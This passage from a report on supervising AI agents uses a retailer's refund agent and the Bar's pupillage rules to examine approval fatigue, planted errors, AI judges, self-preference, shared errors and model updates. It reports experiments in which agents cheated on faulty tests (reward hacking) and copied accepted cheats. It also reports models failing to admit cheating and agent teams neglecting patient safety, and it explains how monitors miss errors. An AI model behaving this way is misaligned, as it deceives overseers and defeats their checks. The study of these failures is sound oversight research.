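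Users choose differently as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. (A turn is one round of the agent's work.)

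Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving every action to stepping in when they see a problem. That is a reasonable way for a programmer to work, and it resembles the move from approval to monitoring. But the figures do not measure whether people interrupt at the right moments. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would give them more to interrupt. Since the default was to ask each time, some of the growth in automatic approval may come from people who wanted to give the agent more independence from the start but only later found the setting.

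The longest uninterrupted runs nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements as likely causes. People may therefore give an agent more freedom without new evidence that the agent has earned it. The same could happen at a retailer if team leaders can change the agent's settings themselves, so the stage should change only after a sign-off.

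### Approval fatigue

People who receive permission requests nearly always grant them. In early 2026 the approval rate was 93%, according to Resilient Cyber. By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

Most commands are harmless, and even a careful user would approve them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. *Claude Code auto mode default August 14*, a commentary by the software company Hyrax, infers from this that users read plans carefully and approve individual commands by reflex. That may be right, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a simple command, such as one that lists the files in a folder.

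Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous. Hyrax reports that human testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this loss of attention approval fatigue.

The company has a commercial interest in these results because it used them to justify making auto mode the default on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. Testers may also care less about a dangerous command than people protecting their own files. But even if real users were three times as attentive, they would still miss more than half the dangerous commands.

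Refund staff may do better, because a refund is easier to understand than a line of code and checking it is their job. They will also see far more than 50 cases a day. The retailer has to measure their catch rate (the share of the agent's real errors that they notice) itself, because it can't infer that rate from a study of programmers.

### Why a low correction rate can mislead

If reviewers never change a draft that was already right, the correction rate depends on two things:

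correction rate = error rate × catch rate

Suppose the agent gets 100 of the 2,000 weekly refund cases wrong (5%), and the reviewer catches one in five of those errors. The retailer records 20 corrections, a rate of 1%, while 80 errors reach customers. Other combinations of error rate and catch rate would also produce 20 corrections.

| Error rate | Catch rate | Corrections recorded | Errors missed |
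|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 2% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 10% | 10% | 20 | 180 |

The correction rate alone does not reveal which row applies.

A reviewer who grows tired can make the agent appear to improve. If the agent's error rate stays at 5% while the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 80% to 20%, the correction rate falls from 4% to 1%. With a threshold of 2%, the agent would then meet the Digital Apprentice scheme's promotion requirements that the correction rate has fallen and is now low. Automatic demotion would not help, because it responds to a rising correction rate. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and recommend that organisations monitor reviewers' attention and periodically test them with planted errors, but their promotion formula does not include the results of those tests.

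Inattentive reviewers also undermine the test for small refunds, which allows at most two errors in 628 cases. An agent that gets 1% of cases wrong should pass only about 5% of the time. If reviewers notice one error in five, they will find errors in only 0.2% of cases, and the agent will pass 87% of the time. For the same assurance with these reviewers, the retailer would need 1,497 cases in a row without a correction, five times the 299 it would need if they caught every error. Improving the reviewing would usually be cheaper.

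### Seeded errors

A retailer can measure the catch rate by planting known errors, called seeded errors. Someone outside the reviewing team takes past cases whose correct outcome is certain and changes one thing in each, such as the amount or the reason for refusing. These cases go into the normal queue, where they should look like any others. The payment system must block the planted refunds even if the reviewer approves them, and the retailer should not count them as the agent's errors.

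If the reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 20%. Dividing the correction rate by it gives the estimated error rate:

1% ÷ 20% = 5%

The retailer probably has about 100 errors a week rather than 20, but 50 planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 10% to 34%, so the error rate could be from about 3% to 10%, before allowing for chance variation in the 20 corrections. If the reviewer caught 40 of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to roughly 4% to 7%. Either result would rule out a promotion that required an error rate below 1%.

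The estimate can also be wrong in ways that planting more errors will not fix. Most seriously, planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors because they are crude, such as a refund larger than the price of the item, but only 20% of the agent's real ones. The retailer would then estimate an error rate of 1.25% from the same 1% correction rate, when the true rate is 5%. Unusually subtle planted errors would make the estimate too high. The safest source of planted errors is mistakes this agent has made, though the retailer knows only about those that somebody found.

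An average across different kinds of error can be just as misleading. A reviewer might catch nearly every wrong amount but almost no misreadings of a warranty. If the planted errors are mostly wrong amounts and the agent's real errors are mostly misreadings, the overall catch rate will greatly overstate how many real errors the reviewer catches. The retailer should calculate a separate rate for each important kind of error, and plant enough errors of each kind to do so.

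Some errors leave no sign in the file. If a customer sends a convincing photograph of somebody else's broken kettle, the reviewer has no better information than the agent. The catch rate and the correction rate for such cases are both zero, so their ratio is undefined. The retailer would need another check, such as inspecting a sample of returned goods at the warehouse.

Reviewers also change decisions that were correct. If they do this to 1% of the 1,900 correct decisions, they add 19 false corrections to the 20 genuine ones. This almost doubles the correction rate and raises the estimated error rate from 5% to nearly 10%. Somebody needs to check that the corrections were right before using the formula.

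Finally, people may work more carefully if they know about the planted errors or learn to recognise them. The retailer wants careful reviewers, so this is a benefit if the planting continues. But if it plants errors only in the month before a promotion, the catch rate will be higher that month than afterwards. The retailer should tell staff that it plants errors, because secret tests would damage trust and staff will find out anyway, but it should not tell them when to expect the errors.

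A second reviewer can provide a check without planted errors. Suppose two people separately review the same 2,000 cases and each finds 20 errors, with four errors on both lists. The second reviewer caught four of the first reviewer's 20, or 20%, so the second reviewer's own 20 are probably about a fifth of the total, which again suggests 100 errors. This method assumes that errors one person misses are no harder for the other to find. If both miss the same difficult cases, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. A second review also doubles the work, so the retailer might use it only occasionally to check the results from planted errors.

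### How much one person can supervise

The Bar limits the number of pupils per supervisor. A self-employed barrister may supervise two at once, one in the non-practising period and one in the practising period, without special authorisation from the Bar Standards Board. Employers can propose other arrangements. The Government Legal Department, for example, found that giving each pupil supervisor three pupils saved time on forms and common problems, but it also had seat supervisors who oversaw the daily work.

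The limit keeps the job manageable but cannot ensure that a supervisor does it. It also does not transfer directly to agents. One person may have to watch many agents at once, and even a limit of two per person would achieve little, because a single refund agent decides 2,000 cases a week. The retailer should instead limit the number of cases each person reviews. At two minutes a case, someone who did nothing else for 35 hours could review 1,050, but probably not attentively. The retailer could plant errors at the beginning and end of each shift to measure how quickly attention falls, and set the length of a reviewing session accordingly.

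Even with such a limit, staff cannot carefully check everything once the agent acts under monitoring, and the stage is not meant for that. The retailer therefore has to choose what they check.

Staff could check a random sample of the agent's work. Suppose they check 160 of the 1,600 small refunds each week, which takes a little over five hours. If the agent normally gets 1% wrong, the sample will contain 1.6 errors on average. If the error rate rises to 5%, the average will be eight. If staff raise the alarm whenever they find five or more errors, they will detect the change within a week about 91% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 2% of normal weeks. Because the sample is random, it can reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought of. But the other 1,440 refunds go unchecked, so sampling suits work where a single error does little harm. It also depends on attentive reviewers.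 If they caught only one error in five, they would find an average of 1.6 in the bad week, the same number that perfect reviewers would find in a normal week.

Reviewing by risk means checking the cases where an error would do most harm. Staff might spend about 13 hours checking all 380 larger refunds and all 20 possible account closures, then add small refunds with warning signs, such as a customer's third claim in a month. This prevents more harm per hour than random sampling, but somebody has to know in advance what is risky. The law centre's staff would not have listed a barrister's citations as a risk, because they had never imagined that the cited cases might not exist. The agent should not decide alone which cases to refer, since it may be confident about a case it has misunderstood.

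The third option, which is closest to the Bar's rule about pupils, is to limit the agent to as many cases as staff can supervise. If absences halve the reviewing team for a fortnight, the agent takes fewer cases, other staff take some of the rest, and customers wait longer. A manager under pressure will want to lift the limit at Christmas, when unusual cases are most common and reviewers are most tired. The retailer can avoid some of the argument over lifting it by agreeing beforehand how many cases the agent may take for each hour of reviewing time. The daily payment ceiling of £8,000 can't replace this limit, because an agent can stay below the ceiling all year without anyone reading its decisions.

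Staff also need time to intervene. A programmer can watch a coding agent for several minutes and stop it halfway through a task, but the refund agent can make a payment in a second. If the payment system waits two hours before sending each small refund, staff who notice a problem can cancel everything still in the queue. The delay makes little difference to customers, and no one has to approve a refund unless an alert goes off.

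These methods work best together. Each week, the retailer could check all 400 of the refund agent's high-risk cases, a random 160 of its small refunds, and about a dozen planted errors, enough to reach 50 a month. At two minutes each, this would take about 19 hours, compared with 67 for checking all 2,000 cases. If the retailer cannot spare 19 hours, it can give the agent fewer cases or hand some of the checking to another AI system, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

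## When the supervisor is itself an AI system

The usual reasons for handing review to AI are volume, speed and cost. An AI system could read all 2,000 of the retailer's weekly cases and check each one before the payment was sent. Staff would need 67 hours to do the same, which would cost about £1,000 a week. An AI system also does not lose concentration towards the end of a shift. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) notes that models are cheap, fast and plentiful, while people who can check their work are not. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medicine, where testing several models on thousands of scenarios produces far more answers than doctors could read.

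An AI supervisor is an AI system that reviews, approves or certifies the work of another AI agent. For the retailer, it could approve single refunds, where a mistake costs perhaps £25, or it could certify that the refund agent no longer needs approval, where a mistake affects every later refund. The Bar lets only certain people make the second kind of decision.

### Who may supervise a pupil

The Bar Standards Board used to set detailed conditions for pupil supervisors, who also needed approval from their Inn. It now lets training organisations choose supervisors, who must normally be practising barristers. An organisation that wants to use anyone else must justify this when it applies for authorisation.

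The organisation should check the candidate's disciplinary record in the Barristers' Register and obtain a declaration that no other disciplinary action is in progress. It is also likely to consider the candidate's experience, the time they can give, and whether they can provide useful feedback. Before taking a first pupil, a new supervisor must have training in the rules, the competences, how to assess a pupil's progress and which kinds of supervision are unacceptable. Refresher training follows every five years, or after three years without supervising a pupil. The Board can also declare anyone unsuitable to supervise, at its absolute discretion.

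These checks rely on the reasonable assumption that an experienced, honest and trained barrister will usually recognise poor work. None of them measures how accurately a supervisor judges pupils. The table shows how far each check applies to an AI supervisor.

| Support for trust in a pupil supervisor | What an AI supervisor has |
|---|---|
| Has passed the stages the pupil is going through | An equivalent: it can take the refund agent's own 628-case test |
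| Practises under professional duties and could lose the right to practise | Nothing similar |
| Has a disciplinary record that others can check | A substitute: error logs and published test results |
| Trains before the first pupil and at set intervals afterwards | A substitute: tests on cases with known answers, before use and at intervals |
| Can be excluded by the regulator | Nothing similar: the retailer can switch it off, but no regulator can stop others from using it |

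The substitute for a disciplinary record is weak because a model's conduct can change completely when it runs in different software, whereas a barrister's record follows the same person from one chambers to the next. A declaration of good conduct would also be weak evidence, since models do not reliably admit to cheating when asked. The substitute for training may be better than the original, because the retailer can measure whether an AI supervisor catches errors, while the Board's rules require only that supervisors have had suitable training.

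An AI supervisor that passes the same test as the agent may still be a poor judge of the agent's work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge and then judge one another's answers. Models that solved more problems also tended to judge answers more accurately. But when they judged their own answers or those of models in the same family (such as different sizes of Llama 3), the better solvers were more likely to accept wrong ones. So while a barrister's skill in court helps when reviewing a pupil's work, a model's skill at handling refunds could make it a worse judge of an agent built on the same model.

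### How accurately models judge agents

AI judges can do very well when given a specific list of things to check. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, compared its AI judge with two people, each of whom marked 50 of the agents' runs. The judge agreed with them on 95.7% of the criteria and 97.0% of the tasks.

A judge can have high agreement and still miss errors. If 5% of refunds are wrong, a supervisor that approves everything will be right 95% of the time and catch no mistakes. (The judge in *iPrefBench* was clearly better than that, because its agreement remained high after a correction for chance.) A retailer needs to know what share of errors the supervisor catches and how often it objects to correct work.

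Harder tests give less encouraging results. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language models judged recordings of agents at work. When they called a run successful, they were right 77–89% of the time, but they recognised only 35–65% of the runs that had succeeded. At a retailer, judges like these would return a lot of good work to staff. The models reliably noticed agents that were stuck in loops but were poor at noticing unwanted side effects, such as a refund agent changing a delivery address while it paid a refund, though only 19 of the recordings contained any side effects.

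*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) is the closest published test to the refund example. It simulates a support desk where an agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the returns policy, confirm that the customer is eligible, refund the exact amount and reply. Mohammadi produced 100 correct runs and 300 with one planted fault each, then had small, freely available models judge them.

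One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as paying without confirming eligibility, left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical.

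At those rates, 2,000 cases with 100 errors would produce about 61 justified alerts and 627 false ones. Staff who found that fewer than one alert in ten was real would soon stop reading them.

The same model did much better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. But it was bad at checking the reply. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the model caught one of the promises every time it appeared but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run as faulty. Stronger models would probably do better, but the retailer should still give its AI supervisor the agent's full record and tell it to check both the steps and the reply to the customer.

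Even a supervisor that notices a problem may fail to stop it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a study of a working agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the system's automatic quality gate reported no failures.

The AI judge in that system wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the customer's basket or with confirming an order. But the judge's scoring form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate ignored these scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues studied a single product, so their figures are weak evidence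 about other judges. A retailer should still test both whether the supervisor can detect a problem and whether its warning then blocks the payment.

### Preference for familiar work

Unlike a pupil and a pupil supervisor, who are always different people, the refund agent and its AI supervisor could be two copies of the same model with different instructions. A model may score work like its own too highly, just as a pupil supervisor may be too generous to a pupil they have grown fond of.

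Ansari and colleagues tested this with 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Eight models answered every question, and each then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it. Because this measure compares rankings of the same answer, a model does not appear biased just because it writes better answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, including models whose answers the others ranked near the bottom. The effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients.

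Deciding whether a refund follows the policy is less a matter of taste than ranking medical advice, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found the bias even where a computer could establish the right answer. They asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Most of the models wrongly passed their own failing code more often than failing code from unrelated models. OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its few mistakes disproportionately involved its own work. The bias was smaller and less certain in a test of whether answers had followed simple instructions, where only two of the 12 models showed a statistically significant effect.

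*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. The researchers suspected that writing style and quality had confounded earlier measurements, so they had judges assess selections instead of written text. The preference disappeared when the source was hidden. A selection's score rose when the researchers labelled it as the judge's own and fell when they labelled it as another's, regardless of who had made it.

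These results are compatible if models respond partly to a familiar style. A refund decision such as "pay £30" has almost no style, so this kind of favouritism should affect the agent's letters more than its decisions. Hiding which model did the work has no downside and may help, but not when the supervisor approves a mistake because it would have made the same one.

### Mistakes that models share

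*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

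Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake on true-or-false claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the models' error rates, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent.

shared error rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the same cases are difficult for both systems.

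Suppose the refund agent gets 5% of its 2,000 weekly cases wrong, or 100 cases, and the AI supervisor would get 10% wrong if it decided them itself. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each decision is either to pay or to refuse, so a supervisor that is wrong about the same case approves the agent's mistake. If their errors are independent, the supervisor misses 10% of the agent's 100 errors, and 10 get through. If they tend to get the same cases wrong, the supervisor could miss 60% of the agent's errors, and 60 would get through. A 60% miss rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 in the formula.

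| Correlation between their errors | Agent's errors that get through each week |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 100 |
| 0.25 | 43 of 100 |
| 0.38 | 60 of 100 |
| 0.56 | 83 of 100 |

In every row, 90% of the supervisor's own decisions are correct. That figure alone is not enough to predict whether it would miss 10 errors a week or 83.

Researchers have measured correlations in this range on other tasks. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the written answers of 15 openly available models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

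Shared mistakes also distort the evidence for promoting the agent. If the supervisor catches only 40 of the 100 errors, the correction rate is 2%, and the agent looks ready for promotion because its supervisor misunderstands the same cases. Tired staff can produce the same false result, but they recover after a rest, while a shared blind spot remains until someone finds it.

### Whether a different model or a panel helps

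One remedy is to choose a supervisor from another company. Experiments by Lu and colleagues support this, since models improved results most when they checked answers from a different model family and least when they checked their own. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by an AI model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. This evidence is weak because two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

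Gorbett and colleagues are more sceptical. They measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false claim, using two methods of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With both methods, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors. But the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

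The results differ partly because the models were judging different things. Lu and colleagues had models check answers written by themselves or by other models, which is closer to what an AI supervisor does, whereas Gorbett and colleagues gave both models the same fixed claims. The retailer should certainly avoid using the same model as both agent and supervisor. But choosing a supervisor from a different company is a poor substitute for measuring how many of this agent's errors that supervisor catches.

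A panel of AI supervisors has similar limits. Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models were worth about 1.4. Six leading models were worth 1.9, and adding five weaker ones raised that to 3.8 because strong and weak models made different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, so independence is useful only if the additional judges are also reasonably accurate.

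Cheaper AI judges may not provide a much more independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with faster, cheaper models and found that both kinds tended to make mistakes in the same places.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Besides catching mistakes, the supervisor may influence how agents behave through its verdicts, especially if the agents can read a shared history of past cases. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

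Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code contained a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written to get round the tests and required the agent to stop and report a task it could not complete. Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% when they worked in teams and could see that a teammate's cheating code had been accepted.

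Better review did not solve the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. For each cheat, a different agent then saw it in the team's record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of these 172 agents cheated too. A retailer that measured only the catch rate would have thought the reviewer was almost perfect.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they did copy the same code much more often when the record marked it as accepted. But any cheat in the record, even a rejected one, also shows other agents a method that works. A pupil who saw a colleague caught copying would have a strong reason not to try it, but many of these agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

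Warnings helped if they came early. When the record did not mark the cheat as accepted or rejected, a message from an honest agent reduced cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%.

These experiments used programming problems that agents could not solve honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Whether agents cheated also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always carry over to new work. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

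The refund agent might discover that its supervisor approves any claim described as "photo received", even when there is no photo. If the agent stores approved cases as examples for later ones, a single approval could teach it to use the phrase every week. The retailer should keep unverified approvals out of any memory that agents consult. It should probably keep rejected tricks out too, though Vaid did not test whether that works.

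### When every agent leaves safety to another

Having a supervisor can also make an agent less careful, or the supervisor may assume that something else will catch a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Anthropic model.

In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the software than when a single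 agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then added reviewers. They tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

The transcripts suggest why. Compared with single agents, teams less often tested the finished software and less often discovered that it would harm patients. When they did discover it, they less often tried to fix the harm. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it occurs in groups of people too. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams, though the analysis cannot prove what caused the gap. The behaviours explained less of the gap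 in a second task, where agents built a news recommender and the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points. The study covers only Anthropic's models.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document stating what the whole system had to do to be safe, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. In the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents, whichever model they used.

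This supports the Bar's practice of naming one person for each pupil, although the named lead here was an AI agent with no career to lose. It also shows how an AI supervisor could do its own job well and still miss a problem. The supervisor might confirm that each refusal follows the written policy while hundreds of honest customers lose refunds because the returns page gives the wrong deadline. The agent applies the policy and the supervisor checks the agent, but neither is responsible for asking why refusals have doubled. Somebody at the retailer needs that responsibility and the authority to stop the refusals.

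### Who certifies the certifier

If an AI supervisor needs certifying before it can certify the refund agent, any AI system the retailer uses to certify the supervisor would need certifying too, and so on up the chain. A longer chain gives little extra protection if every system in it has the same blind spot. For example, if they all misread a warranty in the same way, they would all approve the wrong refund.

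The Bar has a version of this problem. Every pupil supervisor was once a pupil whom an older barrister signed off, so a bad habit could pass from one generation to the next. Judges, opponents and clients limit this risk because they see the work from outside the chain and can object to it, as the council's solicitor did when he could not find the five cases in *Ayinde*. A chain of AI supervisors also has to end in something other than another model's opinion, and there are three plausible places for it to end.

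**Human judgement.** A member of staff can decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI systems' decisions. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share. The human answers do not have to be perfect. When the researchers deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the trusted answers, the average correlation they measured between the judges' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But human reviewers still need checking. In one batch of conversations from the coffee-ordering agent, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second round of review confirmed only 85.

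Weber and Taneja's promotion rule requires a person to authorise each move. If that person looks only at an AI judge's scores, the AI judge still effectively makes the decision, so the person's signature alone does not end the chain of supervision.

**Checkable outcomes.** Some facts eventually show whether a decision was right. The warehouse can see whether the returned kettle is broken, and the courier's records show whether a parcel arrived. These facts do not depend on how any model interprets the policy. But they often arrive after the payment, and in many cases they never arrive. For example, nobody will inspect a £20 kettle that the customer was allowed to throw away. Outcomes can also mislead if an agent can influence them. In Vaid's experiments, passing the visible tests was supposed to show that the code worked, but agents cheated to pass them. Vaid therefore suggests accepting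 work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see.

**Computer-checked results.** Ordinary software can confirm that an order exists, that the refund is no larger than the price, and that the agent checked eligibility before paying. It applies the same rule every time and does not share a language model's misunderstandings. Mohammadi's testbed included a checker with eight such rules. It caught every fault of four kinds but none of the other two kinds, one of which was the invented promises. It raised no false alarms on the correct runs. In mathematics, software can check every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Most refund decisions cannot be reduced to steps like that, because a program cannot prove that a customer's description of a product fault is true.

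It makes sense for the retailer to use all three in order of cost. Software should check whatever a rule can express, the AI supervisor should read the rest, and people should examine outcomes and a sample of cases. The AI supervisor can then approve individual refunds. The head of the refunds team should still decide whether to promote the agent, and needs to see evidence that came from neither AI system before doing so.

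### Testing an AI supervisor

An AI supervisor can take tests that no human pupil supervisor could. That is a reason to measure its accuracy, though doing so may seem unfair when the Bar trusts human supervisors without measuring theirs.

The retailer could plant 3,000 errors in past cases and have the AI supervisor review them all in an afternoon. If it caught 90%, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. A person who caught 45 of 50 planted errors would also score 90%, but their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. They would have to review cases for 100 hours to match the precision of the larger test, and they would probably be less attentive by the end.

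The supervisor can also review each case twice, once with the planted error and once without, with no memory of the first review. Mohammadi recommends scoring it by the percentage of faulty versions it flags minus the percentage of correct versions it flags. A supervisor that flags 90% of the faulty versions and 2% of the correct ones scores 88 points. One that flags 60% of both scores zero, even though its catch rate alone would look useful. Running an identical case ten times shows whether the verdict is stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. In Mohammadi's test, taking the majority of three verdicts from the same model brought no measurable improvement.

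Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The retailer could ask its supervisor, in separate sessions, whether a customer is owed a refund and whether the customer is owed nothing. This test takes little enough compute to run on every case, but it misses confident mistakes, because a supervisor that consistently misreads the warranty will give two wrong answers that agree with each other.

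Finally, the retailer can test several candidate supervisor models on the same cases and choose the one that catches the most of this agent's errors. Chambers can't choose a pupil's supervisor this way, because they can't have several barristers each supervise the same pupil through the same six months.

Tests on this scale can measure very precisely how often one configuration of the supervisor catches the kinds of error planted, but the result applies to the agent's real errors only if the two are alike. In the running example, the supervisor might catch 90% of planted errors and only 40% of the agent's own, because people invented the planted ones and the agent's come from misunderstandings that the supervisor shares. If the retailer planted 30,000 errors instead of 3,000, it would measure the first rate more precisely but learn nothing more about the second. The supervisor might also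 recognise planted cases and treat them differently, and any result applies only until the supervisor's underlying model changes.

The agent's past mistakes make better test cases only if the supervisor did not find them itself. The supervisor would probably score close to 100% on errors it has already caught, because none of them come from its blind spots.

A test with 3,000 planted errors could entirely miss the difference between 10 and 60 real errors getting through each week, so the retailer needs people to check what the supervisor approved. Suppose staff decide a random 160 of the approved cases again from scratch each week. They will usually find one error or none if 10 are getting through, and about five if 60 are. An alarm set at three errors would go off in about nine out of ten weeks at the higher rate and about one in twenty at the lower one, provided the staff catch the errors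 in the cases they check.

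## When a sign-off stops being valid

A provisional practising certificate attaches to a person. A pupil who returns from a fortnight's holiday has the same training, memories and habits as before, so nobody needs to certify the pupil again. People change through illness, overwork or a move to a new field, but usually slowly enough for colleagues to notice.

The head of the refunds team signed off one particular configuration of the refund agent, based on 628 cases. If the model's developer releases an update on Tuesday, the agent may have the same name, login and payment limits on Wednesday as it had on Monday, but those cases came from a different agent.

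One sign-off can also cover many agents. In a busy week the retailer might run fifty copies of the refund agent, and a supplier might run thousands for different shops. Evidence about one copy counts for all the others with the same configuration, but the copies also share every fault, whereas ten pupils with ten supervisors would make different mistakes at different times. If an update makes the refund agent misread a warranty that applies to a tenth of small refunds, all fifty copies will misread it, and 160 cases a week could go wrong from the first day.

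If each copy of an agent stores its own notes on past cases, fifty copies that started out identical will differ by the end of the month, and testing one will reveal less about the others. The retailer could avoid this by giving all the copies a single memory that only staff can add to.

### Updates that undo earlier successes

A new model is usually better on average than the one it replaces, so people may assume it can do everything the old one did. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested this on models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. They kept the instructions the same, replaced each model with its successors, and compared the grades with human ones. Since this is a judging task, the results matter for AI supervisors as well as agents.

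When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, exact agreement with the human grades fell from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. In 28.0% of all cases the older model had been right and the newer one was wrong. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, released close together, that share was only 2.3%. An update that improved overall agreement, from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5, still turned 5.7% of grades from right to wrong. (Yu and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the older model's correct grades, but they fit the accuracy figures only as shares of all grades.)

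With a second set of instructions, which split the grading into separate questions, GPT-5 Mini agreed with people slightly more often than its predecessor did. The update therefore did overall harm with only one of the two sets of instructions.

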